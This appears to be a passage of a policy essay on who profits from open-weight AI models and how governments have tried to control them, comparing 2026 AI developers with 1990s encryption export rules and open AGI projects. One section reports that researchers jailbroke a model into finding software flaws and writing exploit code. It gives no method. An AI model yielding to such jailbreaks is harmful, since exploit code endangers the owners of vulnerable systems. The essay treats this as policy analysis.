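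Size can also keep small hosts out. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than an eight-chip H200 server can hold. Moonshot also delayed releasing the weights, so rivals couldn't download them for the first one to two weeks, when interest was highest. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) dates the model's debut to the week before 20 July, and *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 27 July.

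### Z.ai's accounts

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has to publish its losses. In its first half-year report as a listed company, covering January to June, revenue rose fivefold from a year earlier to about 950 million yuan, but research and development cost more than twice that, 2.13 billion yuan, according to *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

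Z.ai's first-half net loss narrowed from 2.36 billion to 2.07 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). But net loss includes changes in the book value of financial instruments, which have little to do with selling AI. Excluding those changes and share-based pay, the loss widened from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. This adjusted loss is the better guide to whether the business covers its costs. It came to 2.1 yuan for each yuan of revenue, down from 9.2 a year earlier.

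Z.ai's main source of income changed within a year. In the first half of 2025, 84.8% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, mostly as one-off projects. A year later that share was 13.5%. Hosted access brought in the other 86.5%, or 825 million yuan, according to *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet Caixin (财新网). Programmers drove the growth, because a coding agent uses far more tokens than a person asking questions.

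So Z.ai now earns most of its money from the service that rival hosts can copy most directly. 东方财富网's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026), an account of the company's results call, gives the gross margin on hosted access as 24.6%, up from slightly below zero. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, (p − c)/p in the notation above. A rival with the same running costs could therefore undercut Z.ai's prices by almost a quarter before losing money.

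The margin also shows how much Z.ai would have to sell. To pay for six months of research at the first-half rate, it would need

2.13 billion ÷ 0.246 ≈ 8.7 billion yuan

of hosted revenue in six months, more than ten times what it had. The gap has since narrowed quickly. Managers told investors that August's revenue from the hosted platform, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion in early July. August alone was worth about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as the whole first half. Six such months at the same margin would yield 1.3 billion yuan of gross profit, or about 62% of the research bill, before Z.ai paid for sales staff and administration. A margin of about 40% would close that gap if research spending stood still, but it rose by some 540 million yuan over the year.

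Training GLM-5 is a small part of this bill. At the exchange rate The Information used for DeepSeek, 2.13 billion yuan is about $317 million, roughly fifteen times the $21 million estimated above for GLM-5's final run.

Z.ai sold shares at HK$116.20 in its January listing, and the price briefly reached HK$2,980 on 22 June. By 31 August it had fallen 60% from that peak to HK$1,195, which still valued the company at HK$556 billion, about $71 billion. A high share price doesn't pay for chips unless the company sells new shares. The January listing raised about HK$4.3 billion, enough for about ten months of research at the early 2026 rate of spending.

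### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral

DeepSeek's sales also rose sharply in the second half of 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that by September its revenue was running at $1 billion a year, more than double the rate of a few months before. That is about $83 million a month, more than its total revenue from January to July. Multiplying a single month by twelve gives a weak forecast, for DeepSeek as for Z.ai, but the increase came from DeepSeek's recent decision to raise its prices.

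In the simple model, a company whose product anyone can copy should not be able to do that. The most likely explanation is a shortage of computing power. Rival hosts can undercut a developer only if they have spare chips, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's own capacity. Chip rental prices also rose that autumn. If so, developers will be protected from being undercut only while the shortage lasts.

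DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Its first round raised more than $7 billion, and Liang put in enough to keep control (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资*), Liang contributed 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion. The national AI investment fund put in about 980 million, or 2%. Every other outside investor had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, and got no votes. The round was worth more than a hundred times DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of the year. By September DeepSeek was seeking another 50 billion yuan, and a securities firm had begun preparing for a possible listing in Shanghai.

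These terms give Liang unusual freedom. He has 20 billion yuan of his own at stake and no outsider has a vote, so he can keep giving models away for reasons other than profit, or stop whenever he likes.

Moonshot is smaller and depends more on outsiders. Its annual recurring revenue, projected from current sales, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*, published in China's National Business Daily, that hosted access supplied more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue. The company said that paying users abroad had grown by 400%. In July it raised $3.5 billion, above its target of $1 billion to $2 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion. It then sought more at $50 billion, although Dina (2026) notes in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open-weight AI was losing money. In September it applied to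 list in Hong Kong. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes its interest in a second listing in Shanghai partly to its need for cash.

Moonshot has also tried to turn rival hosts into paying partners. China Money Network reports talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue if they host Kimi. A cloud company that can download the weights has little reason to pay for them, so Moonshot must have something else to offer, perhaps early access to new versions or engineers who know how to run such a large model. If the talks succeed, Moonshot would earn a share of sales it now risks losing altogether.

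Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, relies more on business contracts. It adapts models to a customer's data, installs them on the customer's machines and increasingly rents out its own computing power. The shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to pay it €100 million over five years, and the French armed forces are a customer. This is close to Red Hat's business, but Mistral also appeals to European governments and banks that want a supplier neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off. They can keep running downloaded weights even if Mistral fails. Mistral also restricts some of its models. It published Large 2 in 2024 under a licence that made commercial users pay, and in 2025 it sold Medium 3 only as a closed product.

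Mistral put its annualised revenue at more than $400 million in February 2026. In September, it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leader. Public money was therefore more prominent in this round than in DeepSeek's, where the state fund was one of the smallest investors.

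The table compares what investors think each company is worth with the yearly rate at which it was earning.

| Developer | Yearly rate of revenue, 2026 | Valuation, 2026 | Valuation ÷ revenue | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion (August) | $71 billion (31 August) | 44 | Hosted access |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion (September) | about $75 billion (sought in September) | 75 | Hosted access |
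| Moonshot | $300 million (June) | $50 billion (sought from July) | 167 | Hosted access |
| Mistral | over $400 million (February) | over €21 billion (September) | about 60 | Business contracts |

The dates don't match exactly, and Moonshot's ratio would be lower if it included sales of K3. Even so, investors who pay 44 times a company's revenue are paying for future growth rather than the profit on its current model.

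### Meta opens, closes and partly reopens

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a different reason to publish weights. It earns nearly all its money from advertising, so releasing the Llama models did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had spent years building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone, and it feared depending on a competitor's AI model. Zuckerberg also argued that if other companies adopted Llama, they would improve the tools around it and lower the cost of running it. He pointed to Meta's published designs for servers and data centres, which suppliers had adopted as a standard, saving Meta billions.

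The argument was sound only if Meta gained more from Llama's spread than its competitors gained from the free weights, and only if Meta did not want to sell models itself. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and set up a new laboratory under Scale's founder. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

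Meta released the new laboratory's first model on 8 April 2026 but kept the weights to itself. *Introducing Muse Spark* presents the model as a first step towards "personal superintelligence". Over the following months Meta added hosted access for developers and a programming tool, Muse Code, so it now has the business that Zuckerberg had said it lacked. Safety may have been a real reason for withholding the weights, but Meta would have had a commercial reason to do so anyway.

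Six months later Meta returned in part to open weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable version on 15 October. This version has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are used for each token, and was given extra safety training. Seven outside services offered it on the first day, and Meta says two Apple desktop computers can hold the whole model. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Meta can use such terms to try to charge the large companies best placed to resell its work, while still letting small ones build on it.

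### Nvidia and Amazon

Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains whenever more people run anyone's models. Its largest customers are a handful of cloud companies and laboratories, several of which, including Google and Amazon, also design their own chips. Open models create other customers, such as banks, universities, governments and small hosts, that can run models they could never train. Nvidia therefore publishes its own Nemotron models, with much of their training data and methods, and tunes them to its hardware. Nemotron doesn't have to be the best open model, because someone who learns to build on Nvidia's chips with it and then switches to Kimi still needs the chips. On an internal test of software engineering that Amazon (2026) ran on its own and rival models, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1 out of 100, while the best open model scored 65.4.

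The best open model on that test was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, and that Amazon designed Ergo together with a new chip system, Trainium3SR. Amazon expects many customers to rent the model from its cloud service instead of running their own copy, and its chips give that service an advantage over rival hosts that download the same weights. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a preview version on the new chips runs at 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service. Amazon plans to tune other developers' models for the same chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about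 how easily Ergo will run elsewhere at first.

Ergo also gives Amazon some bargaining power. Amazon resells models from Anthropic, in which it has invested billions, and having a capable model of its own limits what any supplier can charge. Amazon also need not recover any of R, in the inequality above, from Ergo, because it can make the money back by renting out chips, storage and databases. This puts Z.ai and Moonshot at a disadvantage, since they have no such business. In Amazon's test, a task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model.

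### For whom it pays

Open weights already suit companies that earn their money elsewhere and hosts that didn't pay for the training, but specialist developers have yet to show that they can profit from publishing them. Z.ai's accounts show that hosted access to an open model can earn a gross profit, which many people doubted a year earlier, but that profit covers only part of its research costs. The other three have shown rising sales but no profit. Openness may not be the cause of their losses, since OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, also spent billions more than it earned in 2025. But a closed developer can raise its prices without another host undercutting it on the same model.

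The developers manage this with models somewhat weaker than the leading ones. On Amazon's software test, the best closed model scored 85.3, about 20 points above Ergo, though Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models. It costs less to follow the leading developers than to stay ahead of them, and customers accept a weaker model if the price is low enough. It is far from clear that the same income could pay for a model better than every closed one, let alone for AGI. For now, founders, technology companies, public funds and shareholders are covering the shortfall, mostly in the hope of later profit.

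That hope gives them a reason to be less open as their models improve, because a stronger model is worth more as an exclusive product and usually costs more to make. Moonshot's delay of a week or two, Meta's paid terms and Mistral's closed models are mild versions of this response. Commercial pressure may therefore keep some dangerous capabilities off the internet without anyone having judged them dangerous. This safeguard is unreliable because a company such as Amazon, or an owner as free as Liang, can afford to publish anyway.

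## Encryption software: publishing code that the law treated as a weapon

Even if a developer is able to publish something dangerous, a government may try to forbid it. The United States did this with encryption software for most of the 1990s. Strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and anyone who sent it abroad without a State Department licence risked up to ten years in prison. A senior State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), warned that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

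An eavesdropper who knows how a program encrypts can still try every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. The government let companies freely export only programs with short keys, such as 40-bit keys, of which there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on a network of university computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities, so the same search would take around 10²³ years.

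### PGP on disk and on paper

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace campaigner in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail and files, in June 1991. Each user has a public key to hand out and a private key to keep secret. PGP generates a random key for each message, scrambles the text with it, and then scrambles that key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient's private key can unscramble the message's key. Zimmermann hurried the release because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read their customers' messages. A friend posted the program on American bulletin boards and internet newsgroups, and copies soon reached other countries.

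Export law could not stop foreigners from improving PGP. Programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand released version 2, with 128-bit keys and a Swiss cipher, in 1992, and Americans could import it freely. US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and closed it in January 1996 without charges.

The export rules didn't cover printed code. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code at the back. Officials replied that the book could be exported freely but a disk with the same code needed a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a scanner could read. Two years later Zimmermann's company published version 5 on paper too. Because of the ban on disks, more than 70 volunteers in Europe spent some weeks on the tedious work of scanning and correcting over 6,000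 pages to release a legal international edition. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government had by then reserved a right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which would have extended the licence rule to such books.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. His source code filled fewer than four pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function, a routine that turns any input into a short output of fixed length. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein meant to show how easily a hash function could be turned into encryption. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, the paper describing it, or a set of instructions in English. It later dropped this claim for the paper.

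Bernstein sued, and in August 1997 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel barred the government from enforcing the rules against him or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She suspended her order during the appeal. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling by two to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because they use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. A licence required before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse this one on grounds as vague as national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

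The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can operate a machine directly. The majority answered that source code must be translated before a computer can run it, and that having a practical function does not remove the protection for what the code expresses.

The ruling was narrower than its reputation as the case that established that code is speech. The judges took no position on object code, the version a machine runs. They also left room for the government to block a publication that would directly and immediately endanger national security, a claim it had not made about Snuffle. The court withdrew the opinion in a September 1999 order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before that happened, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the suit, so the opinion is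 influential but not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing of civilian encryption at the end of 1996, told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, a ruling that still stands. But the court said that national security can outweigh that protection, and that judges should consider what code does when they decide how far the government may restrict it. The government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules.

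The government would pass Junger's test more easily with a model that can break into computers than with Snuffle. The case for treating model weights as speech is also weaker, because nobody reads them to learn an idea, so they resemble object code more than source code. PGP could be printed in books, but printing the 744 gigabytes of GLM-5 at two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page would take about 300 million pages. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should protect free expression anyway. Under the reasoning in Bernstein, such a system would need clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court. In February 2026 another federal appeals court ruled against a publisher of files for 3D-printed guns, which suggests that judges won't protect every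 file merely because it is code.

### Why the controls gave way

American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors without any clear gain in security. Their executives pointed out that criminals and terrorists could already use powerful programs developed overseas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints*. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption too, and a bill to free exports had wide support in Congress.

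The White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. Under the January 2000 rule, people could post encryption source code online if they sent the government the code's web address. The lawsuits added pressure, but the government would have had commercial reasons to relax the rules even if it had won in court.

### What export law covers now

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations exempt most software published without restrictions on redistribution. In the 1990s, the department did not extend this exemption to encryption software. Published encryption source code now qualifies, though people who publish non-standard cryptography must still notify the government.

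The same exemption covers published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fifteen times the estimate given earlier for GLM-5, to the export control list under the number 4E091. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule left out any model whose weights were public. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in a restricted country, but not to publish them for every laboratory in the world. The exemption was a poor guide to danger, but it had a practical basis, since nobody can contain weights once they are public (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

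The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Reddie describes the 4E091 requirement as unenforced. The department could bring the requirement back without the exemption, as it once did for encryption, but that would invite Bernstein's argument again. A second Just Security article objects that such controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

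*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, Lawfare, September 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce those risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The way models are made and run suggests two. Before release, a licence rule can reach the weights because they are on a few companies' servers. After release, users still need chips, which Washington already controls. Chip controls are better at slowing a rival laboratory than a lone attacker, who needs only a few rented chips. Renting is also a legal gap, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American technology over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover such use (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

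### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive use. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and hundreds of millions of people lost access within hours. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it did this because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

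The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known.

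The order came as a letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. Such letters are an old tool, but the legal basis for this one was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export only if it is "released", and that someone who queries Fable never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy Fable's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the rules do not treat giving object code to foreigners in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source from it. The article also suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for published software. That argument seems weak, because the company had offered access to a service without publishing the model itself.

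The order affected users unevenly. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. On 26 June, Commerce let selected American firms and agencies back onto Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

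In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models, and the government could do nothing about copies of it, although it could switch off Fable in an evening.

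*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for the flaws in Amazon's report, though the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests. It is less persuasive for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Withdrawing Mythos 5 kept people from using an ability that no rival could replace.

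The table sets what the law covers beside what anyone can take back.

| Item | US export law | Can its maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| PGP's code in a book, 1995 | Exempt | No |
| PGP's code online, 1995 | Licence required | No |
| Published model weights, 2026 | Exempt | No |
| Weights on the developer's servers, 2026 | No general rule in force; Commerce can demand a licence by letter | Yes, unless someone steals them |
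| Answers from a hosted model, 2026 | Disputed | Yes, within hours |

Export law was least certain about hosted access, yet that was where the government's order worked best.

### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It lets a shopper send a card number safely. It can also help a smuggler hide a plan, but the smuggler still has to carry it out by other means. The fears of the 1990s can also be checked against the US courts' annual wiretap reports, which began counting encryption soon after the rules changed. The report for 2012 was the first to include cases in which encryption defeated investigators, four out of about 3,400 authorised wiretaps. The number grew as phones began to encrypt messages by default. The reports leave out intelligence agencies, whose losses may have been greater, and police who never sought a warrant because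 they expected to fail. Still, the harm was slow enough for governments to adapt, often by hacking phones or getting data from companies.

The controls themselves did lasting damage. The rule that had made weak keys necessary for export was relaxed in 2000, but many web servers kept accepting those keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use them, in an attack called FREAK.

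A model that can attack computers is partly like encryption, because defenders can use it too, but it endangers people who never chose to run it. A system that could design a dangerous pathogen is even less like encryption. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and a single successful user could harm millions of people. Governments could deregulate encryption and watch the results, but they cannot safely do the same with a system like this. The good outcome with PGP is therefore weak evidence for publishing one.

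Advanced AI models are also harder to produce than encryption software. A graduate student wrote Snuffle in four pages, and competent programmers in dozens of countries could write something similar, but few organisations can afford to train a model like GLM-5. A government therefore has a better chance of restraining these few developers before release than it had of restraining thousands of cryptographers. That advantage lasts only until a developer outside its reach publishes an equally capable model, which is one reason some American officials want to bar Chinese open-weight models.

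## OpenCog and the Thousand Brains Project: building general intelligence in public

Snuffle filled four pages, while GLM-5 fills 744 gigabytes and took millions of dollars' worth of computing to train. Some researchers expect that the hard part of AGI will be the ideas, and that a fairly small program, like Snuffle, could hold them. Two groups are writing such programs in public. OpenCog combines several methods of reasoning and learning around a shared memory. The Thousand Brains Project imitates the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Anyone can download the code of either, and there is no sign that anyone has gained a dangerous ability from it.

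### OpenCog's design

According to his website, Ben Goertzel co-founded OpenCog in 2008 and has run an annual research conference on AGI since 2006. OpenCog's central component is the AtomSpace, a database that stores knowledge as a network. Each link in an ordinary network joins two points, but a link in the AtomSpace can join any number of points or other links, so it can hold a statement about a statement, such as "Ann believes that the ball is red". Numbers attached to each statement record how strongly the evidence supports it and how much evidence there is.

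Several programs work on this memory at once. MOSES breeds small programs, keeping and varying the ones that do best. An attention system gives more computing time to whatever matters most for the current goal. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Suppose a robot knows that 90% of the toys in a box are balls and that 80% of balls roll. To estimate how many of the toys roll, it also needs a figure for things that aren't balls. If 20% of all the objects it knows are balls, and 30% of all objects roll, then the share of other objects that roll is

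(0.30 − 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.80 = 0.175

and the estimate for the box is

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.175 ≈ 0.74

The rule assumes that being in the box doesn't affect whether a ball, or anything else, rolls. An engineer who doubts the answer can read each step and find the bad number, which is much harder with a language model's weights.

Open Hub, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the original OpenCog under the AGPL, so anyone who hosts a modified version for others must share their changes. People who run a modified version privately don't have to share anything, so they could develop a dangerous version without disclosing it.

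### Hyperon and the code in 2026

The AtomSpace still has active maintainers, but OpenCog's GitHub page lists three of the main parts of the planned mind (PLN, MOSES and the attention system) among its "fossils", abandoned experiments that were educational but "turned out to be unworkable". The project also tried to earn money from the code through robots, finance and genomics, but the same page says these ventures "don't pay the bills".

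*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to OpenCog, written mostly from scratch on similar principles. Hyperon has a new AtomSpace and its own programming language, MeTTa, and its developers are trying PLN and the attention system again. SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded in 2017, leads the work. It raised $36 million that year by selling a cryptocurrency, so speculators in its tokens paid for much of the early development. At least one part of Hyperon has looser terms than OpenCog's AGPL. Open Hub's *metta-wam* page lists a tool that translates MeTTa programs under the LGPL with an exception, which lets a closed product include the tool if changes to the tool itself stay open.

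The project is small. Open Hub's *hyperon-experimental* page lists 30,005 lines in the main code and 13 active contributors, compared with the 3,021 developers who worked on a single release of Linux. The COCOMO II formula given earlier estimates that rewriting those lines would take 2.94 × 30^1.1 ≈ 124 person-months, or about ten years for one programmer. The estimate excludes separate components such as MORK, an engine meant to let Hyperon search very large AtomSpaces held in a computer's memory. In February 2026 the Python package had reached version 0.2.10, according to PyPI (2026), the site that distributes it.

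By summer 2026 the team also had OmegaClaw, an agent that joins large language models to Hyperon's memory and reasoning. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel calls it "not yet an AGI". He also reports that many people at that year's AGI conference were telling their AI agents to download published papers, including his, and turn them into a working AGI. He doubts this will work if the agents combine dozens of components at once, because each one needs a lot of adjustment between a small test and real use. He proposes adding one mechanism at a time, measuring what it improves and damages, and keeping it only if the gain is real.

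### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, led the company Numenta through nearly two decades of research on the neocortex. In his theory, the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of whole objects. The Thousand Brains Project's program, Monty, has units called learning modules that act as columns.

Monty learns an object, such as a mug, by moving a sensor over it while a module records what the sensor detects and where, in coordinates fixed to the mug. When the module is later given an unknown object, each observation rules out the candidates that lack that feature in that place, and the module can choose the next movement to distinguish between those that remain. Several modules can compare their results through a common message format to reach an answer. Learning mostly means storing new associations,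 so Monty can learn an object from a few observations and needs far less computing power than a language model. Its abilities are also far narrower, and today it does tasks such as recognising household objects.

Numenta released the code under the MIT licence in November 2024 and made the project an independent non-profit in January 2025. The MIT licence covers copyright but doesn't mention patents, and Numenta holds several on this technology. Numenta's *What are the patent and licensing rules for my HTM implementation?* had already warned programmers working with an earlier technology that an MIT label on their own versions could mislead people, since Numenta's patents might still apply.

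The Thousand Brains Project's *Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained* sets out in full Numenta's patent pledge for Monty. Numenta will not enforce the listed patents against anyone, as long as they and their affiliates do not assert patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees, or profit from such claims. If someone sues, Numenta may use the patents in response. Neither the pledge nor the licence restricts how Monty is used, so a maker of armed drones gets the same rights as a hospital.

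Viviane Clay, director of the Thousand Brains Project, argues in the project's forum discussion *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing* that no single well-meaning group could keep a powerful technology to itself, so trying to withhold it from malicious people would be hopeless. Publishing the code and training data lets outsiders find faults and prepare defences, and publishing research meetings long before the ideas work gives policymakers more time to respond. Clay also fears that a few companies or governments would otherwise control the technology.

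A forum member called ash had heard this reasoning before, and thought that open face recognition, voice cloning and image generators had mainly helped rich organisations and criminals while ending other people's careers. Robots would make the imbalance worse, ash argued, because anyone can rent a server but few people can get a factory. Clay agreed about hardware but replied that Monty is nowhere near replacing anyone's job, which leaves time to adapt.

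Another member gave an example of steering a project without owning its copies. He had published a modification of the video game Arma 3 under the AGPL, and more than a hundred communities ran their own versions, some with changes that spoiled the game. He put corrections into updates that the communities wanted for other reasons. Most accepted them, but a minority refused. That is tolerable in a game, but with a dangerous system the people who refuse the update are the main concern.

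### Nine proposals for a friendly AGI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that anyone can guarantee that an AGI will treat people well, so they look for ways to improve the odds. They prefer open development but call this an intuition, and they accept that terrorists could copy an open project and build something terrible.

Goertzel and Pitt distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Such groups also keep secrets badly, since a member may defect, a faction may take over the leadership, or outsiders may use force. Open code gets more criticism, because theorists can look for flaws in an actual design. But people have to read the code for this to help, as Heartbleed showed, and Hyperon has only 13 active contributors. Goertzel and Pitt also observe that terrorist groups have made little use of the dangerous knowledge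 already in textbooks, apparently because their members rarely have the skill to turn it into working technology. That was a fair observation in 2012, but it is less reassuring now that people without that skill can ask an agent to turn 25 papers into code. It would not apply at all to a finished AGI, which would supply the skill itself.

They write that some of their proposals assume an open project, without sorting them. The table does so from their descriptions.

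| Proposal | What it involves | Does it depend on open code? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for ethical knowledge | A design that can learn ethics from cases, empathy, rules and habit | No |
| Ethical teaching in stages | Examples and feedback first, abstract principles later | No |
| Stable goals | A few lasting top goals, from which the system derives the rest | No, and anyone with a copy can change the goals |
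| Slow early self-improvement | A system that consults people as it rewrites itself | No, and anyone with a copy can remove the consultation |
| Links to the "Global Brain" | Contact with the internet and a wide range of people | No, hosted access would do |
| Consensus between opposing views | Online tools that help people work out shared values for the AGI | No, though it needs public participation |
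| A community of AGIs | Many systems of similar power that correct one another | Partly, if independent groups are to run and inspect them |
| Software and ethics advancing together | Theory that researchers revise after each experiment | Partly, since outsiders can test their theories on real systems |
| AGI sooner rather than later | Serious work while slow computers still limit the pace | No, though sharing may speed it up |

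Open code helps with two of the nine and makes two others easier to defeat. Goertzel and Pitt come close to saying so. They imagine an "AGI Nanny", a system powerful enough to police the world and hold back more dangerous AGIs until people understand them better. They then imagine a second team using a copy of the same code to quickly build an AGI that rapidly improves itself.

The advice to start early has not worked out well for OpenCog. It was meant to let researchers learn how AGIs behave while computers were too slow for sudden leaps in ability. Computers then became much faster, and other people used them to build powerful language models while OpenCog was still testing its own components.

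### The least careful user

If a published program were enough to run an AGI, everyone's safety would depend on the most reckless person with a copy. Suppose that n groups can run the system, and that each has a small, independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

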